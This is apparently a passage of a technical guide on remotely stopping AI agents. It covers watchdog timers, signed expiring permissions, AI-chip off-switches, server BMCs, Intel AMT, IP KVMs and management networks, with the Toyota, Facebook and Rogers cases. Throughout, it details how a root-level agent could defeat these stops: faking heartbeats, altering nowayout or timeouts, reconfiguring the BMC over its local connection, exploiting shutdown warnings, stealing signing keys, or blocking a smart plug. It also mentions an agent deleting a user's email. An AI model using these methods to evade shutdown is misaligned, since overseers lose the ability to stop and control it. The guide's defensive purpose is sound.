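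The watchdog's question tests the host's health and offers little protection against an agent. The host's software contains the method for computing the answer, so an agent with root access can compute it too, or leave the answering program running.

### Who can disarm the timer

The counter can be in the operating system, on the processor or its chipset, in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), or in a separate chip. Its location determines what it shares with the software it supervises.

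| Location of the timer | Who can disarm it | Accidental faults that can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Root | A crash severe enough to stop the kernel's own timers |
| Processor or chipset | Usually root, unless the hardware locks the settings once the timer starts | A fault in circuitry the timer shares with the processor |
| BMC | Usually root, through the server's internal connection to the BMC, and anyone with the BMC's password | A crash of the BMC's firmware |
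| Separate chip | No software, if the heartbeat wire is the only connection; otherwise any software that can change the chip's settings | A fault in the chip or in its connection to the reset line |

A user-level agent normally cannot disarm any of them. Against a root-level agent, the separate chip is the strongest choice, but only if the agent cannot change the chip's settings. In the Texas Instruments chip, for example, the length of the answering window depends on register values, so an owner would need to check whether the host can rewrite them. Simpler chips avoid this problem by taking their timeout from a fixed component on the circuit board.

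Designers of safety equipment often put watchdogs in more than one place. A Texas Instruments safety manual for car microcontrollers (2025) covers two kinds of on-chip watchdog and lists an external watchdog as a separate safety mechanism. According to the manual, the chip's windowed watchdog can trigger either a reset or an interrupt. A reset is safer for stopping an agent, because software with root access can often control what an interrupt does.

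### The Linux interface

On Linux, programs reach the watchdog through the file /dev/watchdog, which normally only root can open. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (2002), part of the kernel documentation, describes the basic operation, which current versions still use. Opening the file starts the timer, and each write to it sends a heartbeat. If no heartbeat arrives within the *timeout*, the hardware resets the machine. Many drivers let a program change the timeout while the timer is running. The hardware may round the value, so a request for 45 seconds can produce a timeout of 60.

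Some drivers also support a *pretimeout*, which triggers an interrupt shortly before the reset so that Linux can save diagnostic information. The pretimeout value is the number of seconds before the reset, so with a timeout of 60 seconds and a pretimeout of 10, the interrupt comes after 50 seconds.

By default, closing the file switches the watchdog off. This is convenient when an administrator stops the heartbeat program on purpose, but a crash of that program can also disarm the timer. Linux has two remedies. With *magic close*, the driver disarms the timer only if the program writes the letter V just before closing the file. A program that crashes doesn't write the letter, so the countdown continues and the machine resets. With the stricter *nowayout* option, closing the file never stops the timer once it has started, even if the program writes the letter.

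The Linux kernel documentation states that with nowayout "there is no way of disabling the watchdog once it has been started". This is true for ordinary programs using the driver, but not for root. Nowayout is a driver setting, so root can change it for the next start or, on many machines, load a different driver. Root may also be able to lengthen the timeout or write to the timer's hardware directly. A timer that locks its own settings until the next reset blocks most of these methods, and a kernel that accepts only signed code blocks some of the others. Neither prevents root from sending heartbeats, so root can keep the timer from expiring without disarming it.

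### Healthy signals from a misbehaving agent

A watchdog checks only whether a signal arrived on time and, in the question-and-answer type, whether the processor calculated correctly. While Yue's agent was deleting email, the Mac mini was working normally, so a heartbeat program on it would have kept sending its signal whether or not the agent knew about the watchdog.

If the heartbeat depends on the agent program running, the watchdog will reset the machine when the agent crashes and leave it running while the agent works, which is the reverse of what the owner wants. A better heartbeat program would check that the agent is behaving properly before sending each heartbeat. The Linux documentation suggests a similar check for web servers, in which the program confirms that the server still responds. But an agent with root access could tamper with a check that runs on the host, and the check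 covers only what its author thought to test.

### Toyota's throttle software

A dispute over a fatal car crash shows how a watchdog can keep receiving heartbeats after a critical part of the system has stopped. In 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control and hit an embankment, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), the plaintiffs persuaded an Oklahoma jury that the car's electronic throttle system was at fault.

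Their software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code with a team for about 18 months. According to the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the engine computer ran 24 tasks, small programs that were all supposed to be active at all times. One, which Barr called Task X, converted the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle setting and also contained all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes. Barr argued that corrupted memory could stop Task X while the other tasks kept running, which would leave the throttle stuck and disable the fail-safes at the same time.

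The watchdog should have detected this and reset the engine computer, which at driving speed would have caused only a brief dip in engine revolutions. Barr testified that it could not, because the heartbeats were sent by a routine attached to a regular timer interrupt, which kept arriving whether or not the tasks were running. According to the slides, which draw on vehicle tests and code analysis, the watchdog caught one of the 24 task failures. In eight other cases the engine stalled or lost power for other reasons, four of them only after the driver changed a pedal's position. The remaining 15 failures went undetected in at least one test.

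NASA had examined the same software earlier, at the request of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) gives a different account of the watchdog, in which the lowest-priority task sends the heartbeats. That task runs only when the others leave it time, so missing heartbeats would reveal an overloaded processor. Barr lists the death of the "idle task" as undetected, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's account if both mean the same task. The disagreement makes little difference to Task X, because a dead task uses no processor time and the lowest-priority task would have kept sending heartbeats, just as the timer interrupt did.

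It is much less certain whether any of this caused the crash. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to a large unintended throttle opening. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the incidents drivers had reported, but added that a lack of proof did not mean it could not happen. Barr replied that NASA had relied on wrong information, such as the belief that the main processor's memory corrected its own errors. Toyota denied any defect and attributed many incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. After the jury awarded $3 million, the company settled confidentially but said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

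NHTSA later rejected Barr's theory in a Federal Register notice (2015) denying a petition about Toyota Corollas with different engine software. The agency objected that nobody had reproduced the failure in real driving and that Barr could not name the specific defect responsible. When testers deliberately killed Task X, the throttle did not open suddenly, and pressing the brake cut power to it. NHTSA also found no complaints or repair data showing the symptoms a dead Task X would produce.

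NHTSA's case against the theory is strong on the cause of the crash, but it supports Barr on the watchdog. By the agency's own description, a throttle that was open when Task X died stayed open until the driver touched the brake. A separate check on a second processor, which compared two readings of the brake switch, then ended the fault without any action by the watchdog. Barr proposed that the second processor also reset the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This rule would compare the machine's behavior with the operator's intent, and it would run outside the software it checks.

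### Permission from an outside supervisor

The same principle suggests reversing the watchdog. Instead of the host reporting that it is healthy, a supervisor outside the host has to keep confirming that the agent may continue, and the machine stops when the confirmations end. The supervisor can be a person or a program on another computer. A small controller with its own processor sits between the supervisor and the machine's power. One cycle works like this:

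1. The controller generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor decides whether the agent may go on. If so, it signs the nonce with a secret key and returns the signature.
3. The controller checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the nonce is the one it has just issued, and restarts its countdown.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the controller cuts the power and keeps it off until someone resets the controller by hand.

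The nonce shows that the permission is fresh. Without it, an agent could record one permission and replay it every minute. The controller should also reset the countdown to its starting value with each permission instead of adding to it. Otherwise, 60-second permissions arriving every 15 seconds would build up a reserve of time.

This arrangement changes the answer to one of the four questions about independence, because blocking a message now stops the machine, whereas an agent that blocks an ordinary stop command keeps running. The host can carry the messages between controller and supervisor, since it cannot forge a signature and withholding one would stop the machine. The machine also stops if the supervisor stops working or the network cable is cut. The remaining weak point is the secret key, because a credentialed agent that obtains it can renew its own permission indefinitely. The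 key should therefore be kept where the host cannot access it, ideally on a device that signs only when a person touches it.

The controller has to be separate from the host, or an agent with root access could change the program that checks the signatures. A supervisor that automatically signs every request is no better than a heartbeat, so its decision has to depend on information such as a person's presence or evidence from outside the host.

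### What an agent can do before the permission lapses

An expiring permission stops the agent after a delay, and an owner can calculate the worst case in advance. If the agent takes *r* actions a second and the permission lasts *T* seconds, it can take up to *r* × *T* actions after the last valid permission is issued. At two actions a second, a 60-second permission allows up to 120 actions. If the controller then needs *d* seconds to switch the machine off, the maximum rises to *r* × (*T* + *d*). Holding down a PC's power button usually takes four seconds, which allows another eight actions, or 128 altogether.

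The typical delay depends partly on how often the supervisor renews the permission. Suppose it renews it every 15 seconds and then decides to stop the agent. The last permission is at most 15 seconds old, so the agent has 45 to 60 seconds left, enough for 90 to 120 actions. For a faster stop, the supervisor can also send an explicit stop order and rely on the timeout only if the order doesn't get through.

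One command can delete a whole directory, so the number of actions an agent can take before its watchdog timer expires does not measure the harm it can do. A timeout of one minute may be acceptable for an agent that only reads documents. Even a few seconds may be too long for an agent that can make payments, and the owner would do better to require approval for each payment.

### The cost of false stops

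A shorter timeout limits the damage an agent can do but makes it more likely that a harmless fault will stop the machine. With a permission every 15 seconds and a timeout of 60, the machine keeps running after two failed renewals in a row but stops after three, because the next one arrives too late. If each renewal fails independently 1% of the time, three fail in a row about twice a year. With a 30-second timeout and the same 15-second interval, a single failure would stop the machine, causing nearly 60 false stops a day.

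Sending permissions more often prevents shutdowns from scattered losses, but real network faults tend to block several permissions in a row. A router that takes two minutes to restart will stop any machine with a 60-second timeout, however frequent the permissions are. Connecting the supervisor directly to the controller by cable removes most such faults. Where that isn't possible, the owner has to choose a timeout longer than the usual outages and accept that the agent can take more actions before it is stopped.

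Each false stop cuts power without warning and can lose unsaved work. Anyone who can disrupt the network can also cause one deliberately. An owner who has lost an afternoon's work a few times may lengthen the timeout to an hour or bypass the controller. To reduce the damage, the controller could signal the operating system to shut down normally at 45 seconds and cut the power at 60 regardless of the response, much as the Linux pretimeout gives the kernel time to save its records. A root-level agent would get 15 seconds' notice but could not use it to prevent the power cut.

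### Expiring permissions inside AI chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes building expiring permissions into the chips that run AI models, mainly to prevent the use of stolen or smuggled chips. Such a chip stops when its permission runs out, even if it is in an unknown place with no internet connection, where nobody could reliably send the signal that a conventional off-switch needs.

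Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks it with a public key wired permanently into the circuit. A valid licence adds a set amount to the block's usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts part of the chip. The block doesn't need a trustworthy clock because the allowance counts operations, not seconds. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so an intruder gains nothing by restarting it.

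Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Instead of defeating a single lock, an attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control, because a few faulty parts would spoil the whole computation. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Petrie recommends mixing several designs in one chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical or technical discovery cannot unlock them all.

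The paper sets out a design and analyses possible attacks on it, but does not present a working chip. Petrie concedes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace existing chips, and that the plan requires the cooperation of the leading chip designers. Adding the blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and faults in them could stop legitimate work. To send out the nonces, the chip must release about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. Outsiders would have to inspect the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys before they could trust the system.

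A thief could use the signing keys to license any chip, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. The paper recommends licences that last for days, to guard against network failures. That is reasonable for smuggled chips but far too long for a misbehaving agent. At two actions a second, a one-day licence could allow 172,800 actions after the authoriser had decided to stop the agent.

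### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, rejects the idea entirely. In August 2025, shortly before Petrie's paper appeared, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he denied that NVIDIA's chips contain any such mechanism and argued that they never should. He was responding to China's internet regulator, which had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

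Reber mainly argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who controlled it could disable hospital scanners or air traffic systems. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber holds that the existence of government access undermined trust in the systems that used it. Reber also objects that a kill switch built into a chip is permanent and beyond the user's control, unlike optional software such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. The post compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

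Petrie's paper doesn't address the post, but parts of the design bear on it. Thousands of varied blocks leave someone trying to unlock a chip with no single point to attack, and requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful. Neither measure fully answers Reber, who is mainly concerned about someone forcing chips to stop. Redundant blocks don't help with that, because withholding licences stops all of them at once. Requiring several parties to sign could even make forcing a stop easier, since not all of them would have to refuse. Long licences and backup keys give the owner some time to react, but they also make a stop slower.

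The objection about control depends on who holds the key. Under Petrie's proposal, an outside authority would hold it, and a chip's owner could not overrule that authority. Someone who puts a controller on their own machine holds the key and chooses the timeout, which makes the device closer to the optional features Reber accepts. If the key is lost or the controller fails, the owner can disconnect the controller and plug the machine straight into the wall, whereas circuits inside a chip can't be bypassed this way.

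## Baseboard management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) on a server's mainboard lets an operator force the server off over a network, so it is the obvious kill switch for an agent running on that server. However, many BMCs also accept commands from the server's own operating system without a password. An agent with root access may therefore be able to change the controller that is supposed to stop it.

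### A second computer on the mainboard

The BMC has its own processor, memory, storage chip and user accounts. Its firmware is often a version of Linux. As the security researcher HD Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026), none of the host's software runs on the BMC. Manufacturers sell BMCs under their own brand names, such as iLO (HPE), iDRAC (Dell) and XClarity Controller (Lenovo).

The BMC runs on standby power, so it works while the rest of the server is off, as Prestwich explains in *Out-of-Band Remote Computer Recovery Concepts and Strategies* (2015). It starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before any host firmware runs, and only cutting mains power stops it.

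The BMC is wired to the server's temperature sensors, reset line and power control. On most servers it can also show the host's screen, send keystrokes and supply a disk image for the host to boot from. According to SecurityWeek, its firmware can access all the machine's resources. This makes the BMC a powerful way to stop an agent, but it also lets anyone who takes over the BMC control the server.

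### From the operator's command to the power circuit

Operators send commands to a BMC using one of two standards. Redfish, from the standards organisation DMTF, uses ordinary web requests. IPMI is older and uses compact binary messages. A forced power-off through Redfish works like this:

1. The operator's computer opens an encrypted web connection to the BMC's own network address and logs in.
2. It sends a request to the server's reset address, with a short text that sets *ResetType* to *ForceOff*. Lenovo's *POST* documents this request for the company's servers.
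3. The BMC checks whether the account has the right to control power.
4. The BMC's web service translates the request into an internal action. OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, has a separate internal action for each type of restart, as Bills describes in *Update to the new ResetType mapping*.
5. The BMC changes the voltage on an output pin wired to the mainboard's power control. On many boards, this imitates a long press of the power button.
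6. The main supply voltages drop and the processor stops. The BMC, still on standby power, now reports the server's power state as *Off*.

In an IPMI 1.5 login, the BMC sends a random challenge and the operator's computer replies with a code, typically calculated from the challenge and the password. Version 2.0 adds a more elaborate exchange. Once logged in, the operator sends a Chassis Control message, in which a single number selects the action. The number 0 forces the power off, according to the specification published by Intel.

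A successful reply to a power-off command doesn't prove that the server is off, because IPMI allows the BMC to reply before it acts. The operator should check the power status afterwards, as server clusters do when they use BMCs to exclude a faulty machine. IPMI's status message shows whether the power is on and separately reports a failed attempt to change it. Redfish has a temporary state, *PoweringOff*, for a server that hasn't finished switching off.

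### Orderly shutdown and forced power-off

Redfish's *GracefulShutdown* only asks the operating system to shut down, so, like a short press of the power button, it fails if the operating system doesn't comply. On Lenovo's servers, it triggers whatever the operating system is set to do when someone presses that button. If nothing happens, Lenovo advises checking that setting or contacting the operating system's vendor. IPMI's optional equivalent imitates a fatal overheating alarm, to which the operating system should respond by shutting down.

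*ForceOff* bypasses the operating system, so the operating system cannot block it. The table compares the main commands, using definitions from DMTF and Intel.

| Redfish command | IPMI number | Effect | Can the operating system prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GracefulShutdown* | 5 (optional) | Requests an orderly shutdown | Yes |
| *ForceOff* | 0 | Cuts the main power at once | No |
| *ForceRestart* | 3 | Restarts the server at once | No, but the server starts again |
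| *PowerCycle* | 2 (optional) | Cuts the main power briefly, then restores it | No, but the server starts again |
| *Nmi* | 4 (optional) | Sends a diagnostic interrupt | Often, because its own code handles the interrupt |
| *PushPowerButton* | None | Imitates a press of the power button | Depends on the server's settings |

*ForceOff* is the right command for stopping an agent, because the agent may start again with the machine after either restart command. *PushPowerButton* is a poor choice because, as DMTF notes, its effect can depend on the machine's settings and on whether the machine is already running.

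If an agent is merely mistaken, an operator can send *GracefulShutdown*, wait a minute, and send *ForceOff* if the server is still on. This is risky if the agent has root and may be resisting, because *GracefulShutdown* gives it notice. If the BMC accepts commands from the host, the agent could use that minute to change the BMC's settings. With such an agent, the operator should send *ForceOff* first, even though unsaved work will be lost.

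*ForceOff* leaves the server in soft off, where an alarm set on its clock or another command to the BMC can start it again. An owner can turn off automatic starts in the firmware settings and protect those settings with a password, or cut the mains supply after the BMC has switched the server off.

### Why the BMC trusts the host

Every BMC that follows the IPMI standard must have a local connection for software on the host. Intel's specification calls this connection "session-less", which means it requires no login. Administrators use it to read temperatures, update the BMC's firmware or replace a forgotten BMC password. Normally only root can use it. The design treats anyone with root on a server as entitled to manage its hardware, which is reasonable for a human administrator but not for an agent running as root.

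How much the BMC lets root do depends on the product. According to Moore, OpenBMC runs commands that arrive over the local connection with Administrator rights, the highest of IPMI's standard levels. HPE's controllers have their own local channel, which can log in the host's software automatically. Lenovo lets owners choose the level of access.

With full access, root can change the BMC's accounts, turn off its remote access or install different firmware. Changing an account could give a root-level agent the powers of a credentialed one, and turning off remote access would block the operator's command. A BMC with an open local connection can therefore reliably stop a user-level agent but not a root-level one.

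The power button may not be independent of the BMC either. ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, from the manual for an Intel server board, lists the front-panel power button among the inputs the BMC monitors. IPMI also has a command that disables the front-panel buttons, which some data centres use to prevent accidental shutdowns. If a server supports this command, its owner should check from outside that the buttons are still enabled and should not count the button and the BMC as separate stop paths.

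The same local access makes the BMC a less reliable source of evidence. IPMI requires the BMC to keep an event log and to make it fully accessible over the local connection. An owner who wants a reliable record should have the BMC send its events to another machine as they happen.

The BMC's trust in the host also limits its watchdog timer, which can switch the server off instead of rebooting it when the countdown ends. In principle, a supervisor on another computer could keep restarting the countdown over the network, as a simple form of expiring permission. But root can also restart the countdown through the local connection, so this works against an agent with root access only if the BMC rejects the host's commands.

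### Closing the local connection

The most important remedy is to use the BMC's own settings to disable the local connection or limit it to reading sensors. Companies that rent out whole servers face the same problem as the owner of an agent with root access, because their customers have root on machines the company still has to control. Moore reports that these companies disable the local connection, and ranks doing so second in a list of protections for operators. Moore also recommends preventing the host from loading the connection's drivers. This is a useful extra barrier, but root can reverse it, so the BMC itself has to block the connection.

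With the connection disabled, monitoring programs on the host can't read the BMC's sensors, the operating system can't use its watchdog, and firmware updates have to come over the network. Some BMCs don't offer the setting, and others keep a vendor's own local channel open after the owner has disabled the standard one. An owner can check whether the connection is closed by running the manufacturer's management tool as root on the host before installing the agent. If the tool can still list or change the BMC's accounts, the connection is open.

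Several other measures protect the BMC:

- **Lock the settings.** Some BMCs have a lockdown mode that rejects changes to settings and firmware until an administrator lifts it. The owner should make sure that the host can't lift it.
- **Update the firmware.** On some older BMC chips, the host could read and write the controller's memory directly. Researchers published this flaw in 2019, and firmware can switch off the access. Updates should come from the manufacturer and be installed over the network.
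- **Turn off IPMI if Redfish is available.** This is Moore's first recommendation. Where IPMI has to stay on, IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends restricting it to a trusted internal network and using its newer encryption option, cipher suite 17, if the BMC supports it.
- **Keep passwords off the host.** Each BMC should also have its own username and password.

The owner also doesn't need an administrator's password to stop a server. An account at IPMI's Operator level can control power but cannot change accounts or disable remote access. openUBMC's *Chassis Control* (2025), which documents another open-source firmware, lists a separate privilege for power management. An owner can use a limited account for emergencies and keep the administrator's password offline. An agent that steals the limited password can't lock the owner out, but it could still switch the server back on, since the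 same privilege allows turning power on and off.

### Checking the controller from outside

An owner should record the BMC's settings before the agent first runs and regularly check them against that record from another computer. The record should include the accounts and their rights, the network settings, the firmware version, the state of the front-panel buttons and the *power restore policy*, which determines whether the server stays off, starts, or returns to its previous state when mains power comes back. An unfamiliar account or a disabled remote connection is a reason to stop the server immediately, by unplugging it if necessary.

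Checks over the network can't detect everything because they rely on the BMC's own responses. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware in the firmware of HPE controllers. It survived reinstallation of the host's operating system and faked BMC firmware upgrades to stay in place. Since reinstalling the operating system doesn't restore a changed BMC, an owner whose agent had root while the local connection was open should reset the BMC's settings and reinstall its firmware by a method that doesn't rely on the old firmware. If no such method exists, replacing the mainboard is the safest course.

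### The security record

In 2013 the security researcher Dan Farmer reported serious defects in IPMI. One option turned off authentication, and the login procedure revealed information that could help an outsider guess a password. Owners can disable the option, but the login procedure is part of the standard, so the only complete remedy is to turn IPMI off. The US government issued an alert that July.

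Ten years later, a team at NVIDIA examined BMC firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI), which many server manufacturers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and confirms that the login weakness from 2013 was still there. The firmware also lacked several protections that are standard in modern operating systems. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which worked on fixes with its customers.

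In June 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published joint guidance on protecting BMCs. CISA (2023) warned that owners often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation. NSA (2023) also highlighted monitoring the integrity of the BMC's firmware.

Two years later, on 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let attackers bypass the login to the Redfish service, so BMCs that use Redfish instead of IPMI still need updates. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Moore, although criminals had exploited others before. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 BMCs on the public internet.

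Moore's research used language models to analyse firmware, processing 38 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a month. It confirmed 123 flaws in BMCs and similar devices from 31 vendors. Most could be used only by someone who already had a valid login, but a few needed none. The research shows that current models can help find such flaws, but people directed the work and tested the results, so it doesn't show that an agent would break into its own server's BMC. Even an updated BMC with its local connection closed may still contain flaws that nobody has reported. An owner of a server that runs a highly capable agent should therefore have a second way to stop it that doesn't pass through the BMC.

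### Business PCs with Intel AMT

Most desktop computers have no BMC, but many business PCs have similar functions built into the chipset. Intel's version, Active Management Technology (AMT), is available on many PCs sold under its vPro brand. It runs on a separate processor in the chipset and uses standby power. An operator can use it over the network to switch the PC off, restart it or see its screen, even if Windows has frozen. Business PCs with AMD processors can support a comparable standard called DASH.

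AMT accepts remote commands only after the owner sets it up, either in the PC's firmware menu or with a program on the host. The firmware menu is better for a kill switch because it doesn't rely on software the agent may later control. The owner should replace the default password, protect the firmware settings with another password, and test a forced power-off while the agent's operating system is running.

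AMT shares some of a BMC's weaknesses. It has a local connection to the host, and what root can change through it depends on the AMT version and how the owner set it up. It also normally uses the PC's ordinary network port, so it has no separate cable. Intel fixed a serious flaw in AMT's login in 2017, so older machines need firmware updates. An owner who doesn't plan to use AMT should disable it in the firmware menu so that an agent can't set it up.

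### Network keyboard-and-screen devices

A PC without AMT can use an IP KVM (keyboard, video and mouse over a network), an external device that plugs into the computer's video output and a USB port. It appears to the host as a keyboard and mouse, and the operator sees the screen and types from another computer.

Typing a shutdown command this way is still an in-band stop. To force the power off, the device also needs wires to the mainboard's front-panel header, so it can imitate a long press of the power button. PiKVM, a popular device based on the Raspberry Pi single-board computer, supports this with an extra circuit board. It also accepts Redfish commands, including *ForceOff* and *GracefulShutdown*, according to *Redfish BMC*, the documentation for aiopikvm, a program that controls PiKVM. The documentation's example uses "admin" as both username and password, which every owner should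 change.

A KVM-over-IP device has an advantage over many BMCs for stopping a root-level agent, because root on the host gives the agent no administrative access to the device. The device captures the host's video output and sends it keyboard input. To take control of the device, the agent would need its password or a flaw in its software. Like a microcontroller wired to the power button, the device needs a power supply, network and password separate from the host's.

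### The Mac mini and other small desktops

The Mac mini, on which Yue's OpenClaw agent ran, has no BMC, no Intel AMT in its current versions and no front-panel header. An IP KVM can show its screen and type commands, but cannot force the power off because there is no header to connect it to. Many other small desktops have the same limitation, although some have a header or solder points for an external power button.

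Someone in the room can still hold down the power button. To stop the machine remotely, an owner can fit a small motorised device that holds the button down, but it may slip or jam and needs regular testing. A switch on the mains supply is simpler and more reliable. The Mac mini has no battery, so it stops as soon as the power is cut.

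## Management networks and network cut-off

Most remote stop commands travel over a network, whether they go to a server's BMC, an IP KVM or a microcontroller wired to the power button. If that network fails, or if the agent controls part of it, the command may never arrive. Cutting the agent's network connection can also stop its work, because it then can't send email, make payments or reach a model that runs elsewhere.

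These two uses can conflict. An operator who unplugs a server's only cable to isolate the agent may also cut off the BMC, and then can't use it to switch the server off. The stop command therefore needs its own route.

### Three ways to connect the controls

A management network carries only the traffic that administrators use to control equipment. In the strictest design that NSA describes, each device has a dedicated management port connected to switches that carry no other traffic. Administrators' computers connect only to this network. An agent with root on the host could reach it only through another device, such as a BMC that accepts commands from the host. For one or two servers, a small switch, a few cables and an old laptop are enough.

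In virtual separation, management and ordinary traffic share switches and cables, and are usually kept apart by virtual local area networks (VLANs). The switch labels each packet with its network's number and delivers it only to that network's ports. The NSA considers leaks the main weakness, since a configuration mistake can send management traffic over the ordinary network, where other devices may capture it. Encryption protects the contents of a leaked command but can't ensure that the command arrives. If the shared switch crashes, both networks fail. Anyone with the switch's password can connect the two networks, and a server that collects logs from both can also become a bridge between them.

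Many servers can instead share one network port between the BMC and the host. The network card checks the address on each incoming packet, sends packets meant for the BMC over an internal connection, and gives the rest to the host. This saves a cable, but root on the host can often change the card's settings or firmware. Some BMCs switch to the shared port automatically when the dedicated one has no cable, so an owner should select the dedicated port in the BMC's settings. The owner can check that this worked by unplugging the host's ordinary cable and seeing whether the BMC still responds.

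| Design | What a root-level agent could interfere with | What one fault can disable |
|---|---|---|
| Separate switches and cables | Nothing directly, if the BMC rejects the host's commands | One of the two networks |
| VLANs on a shared switch | Delivery of commands, if the host's traffic overloads a shared link | Both networks |
| Port shared with the host's network card | Often the card's settings and firmware | Both the host's connection and the BMC's |

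### Console servers, jump hosts and cellular links

Routers, switches and many servers have a serial port, a connection that carries text one character at a time. A serial console server has many of these ports and one network connection. An operator who logs in to it can type commands to any attached device, even one whose network settings are broken. The NSA recommends such connections for critical devices because they create a "protocol break", which means that an intruder who controls one router can't use its serial line to send network packets to the others.

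A server's serial port often connects to a login prompt from the host's operating system, so a shutdown command typed there is in-band, as it is with an IP KVM. A serial console is more useful when it connects to equipment outside the host, such as the network switch or the rack's power strip.

A jump host is a computer that administrators must log in to before they can reach anything else on the management network. The other devices accept commands only from the jump host, so an intruder on an ordinary machine can't contact them directly. NSA recommends at least two jump hosts, in case one fails, and logins that require more than a password. If the extra step is touching a hardware key, an agent that has copied the password still can't complete it. NSA wrote this advice for routers and switches, but it suits BMCs equally well.

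A cellular modem gives the console server or jump host its own outside connection, so the operator can still log in when the building's internet is down. That connection is independent only if the mobile network and the main connection belong to different companies. The owner should test the signal where the equipment stands, since server rooms are often in basements. No management device should be directly reachable from the internet, so the operator should connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that only authorised devices can join.

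### Hidden dependence at Facebook and Rogers

Two large outages show how a management route can fail along with the network it is supposed to control. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command was meant to assess capacity on the backbone, the company's private network between data centres. A bug kept a checking program from blocking it.

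The engineers then couldn't log in to the data centres. The company reported, "Our primary and out-of-band network access was down", but didn't say in its account why the out-of-band route failed. The engineers had also lost the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but they were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. Without DNS, many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. An owner can avoid this dependence on DNS by writing down the numeric address of each power controller and keeping the software for reaching it on the operator's own computer.

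Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down. The routers were also hard to modify, even with physical access. The company still considered the protection worth the delay. The balance may be different for a machine that runs an agent, because the agent can continue during the delay. A locked server room can still allow a fast stop if someone on duty has the key or if there is a power switch outside the door.

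On 8 July 2022, an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, cut off more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, staff had deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the network's central routers, and the flood of data crashed them within minutes. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review commissioned by Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, found that the management network relied on the same routers. When they failed, remote staff lost access to the equipment they needed to repair. The company's network operations centre also had no backup connection from another provider.

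The staff also depended on Rogers for their own phones and internet. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from competing operators to its sites so that employees could talk to one another. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers couldn't initially read the failed routers' error logs. Xona Partners also blame the several changes Rogers had made that night, which made it hard to tell which one to reverse.

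Rogers has since built a separate management network with its own routers and added connections to its console equipment from other companies. Xona Partners advised adding satellite links at the most important sites. According to CRTC's *General Information*, which lists correspondence about the outage, Rogers wrote in July 2026 that it had confirmed a year earlier that all the measures recommended in the review were in place.

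Neither outage involved an attacker or an AI agent, and the engineers were trying to restore equipment, not stop it. But a remote stop command would have met the same obstacles. An agent with access to a company's routers could accidentally cause a similar failure during maintenance.

Both companies had run emergency drills that missed the problem. Facebook regularly took whole data centres offline in drills but had never simulated losing the backbone. According to Xona Partners, earlier drills at Rogers had revealed neither the missing backup connection nor the staff's dependence on the company's phones. A useful drill for a stop path is to switch off the ordinary network and then try to stop the machine.

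### One Wi-Fi network at home

A home setup can have the same hidden dependence. Suppose an agent runs on a desktop computer, and the owner plans to stop it with a smart plug controlled from a phone, with all three on the same Wi-Fi network. With many plugs, the command goes from the phone through the router to the manufacturer's servers on the internet, then back through the router to the plug. The command fails if the router, the internet connection or the manufacturer's service is down. Most plugs keep their last setting when they lose their connection, so the computer stays on.

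The agent may also be able to interfere with this path. If the router's password is saved in the computer's browser, even a user-level agent might log in and block the plug, perhaps while trying to fix a slow connection. Some plugs accept commands from any device on the same network, which would let the agent operate them directly. Switching the phone to mobile data means the phone no longer depends on the home network, but the plug still needs that network to receive the command.

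Several changes reduce the problem:

- Put the plug on the router's guest network, if the router prevents devices there from communicating with the main network. This is virtual separation, so both networks still fail if the router does.
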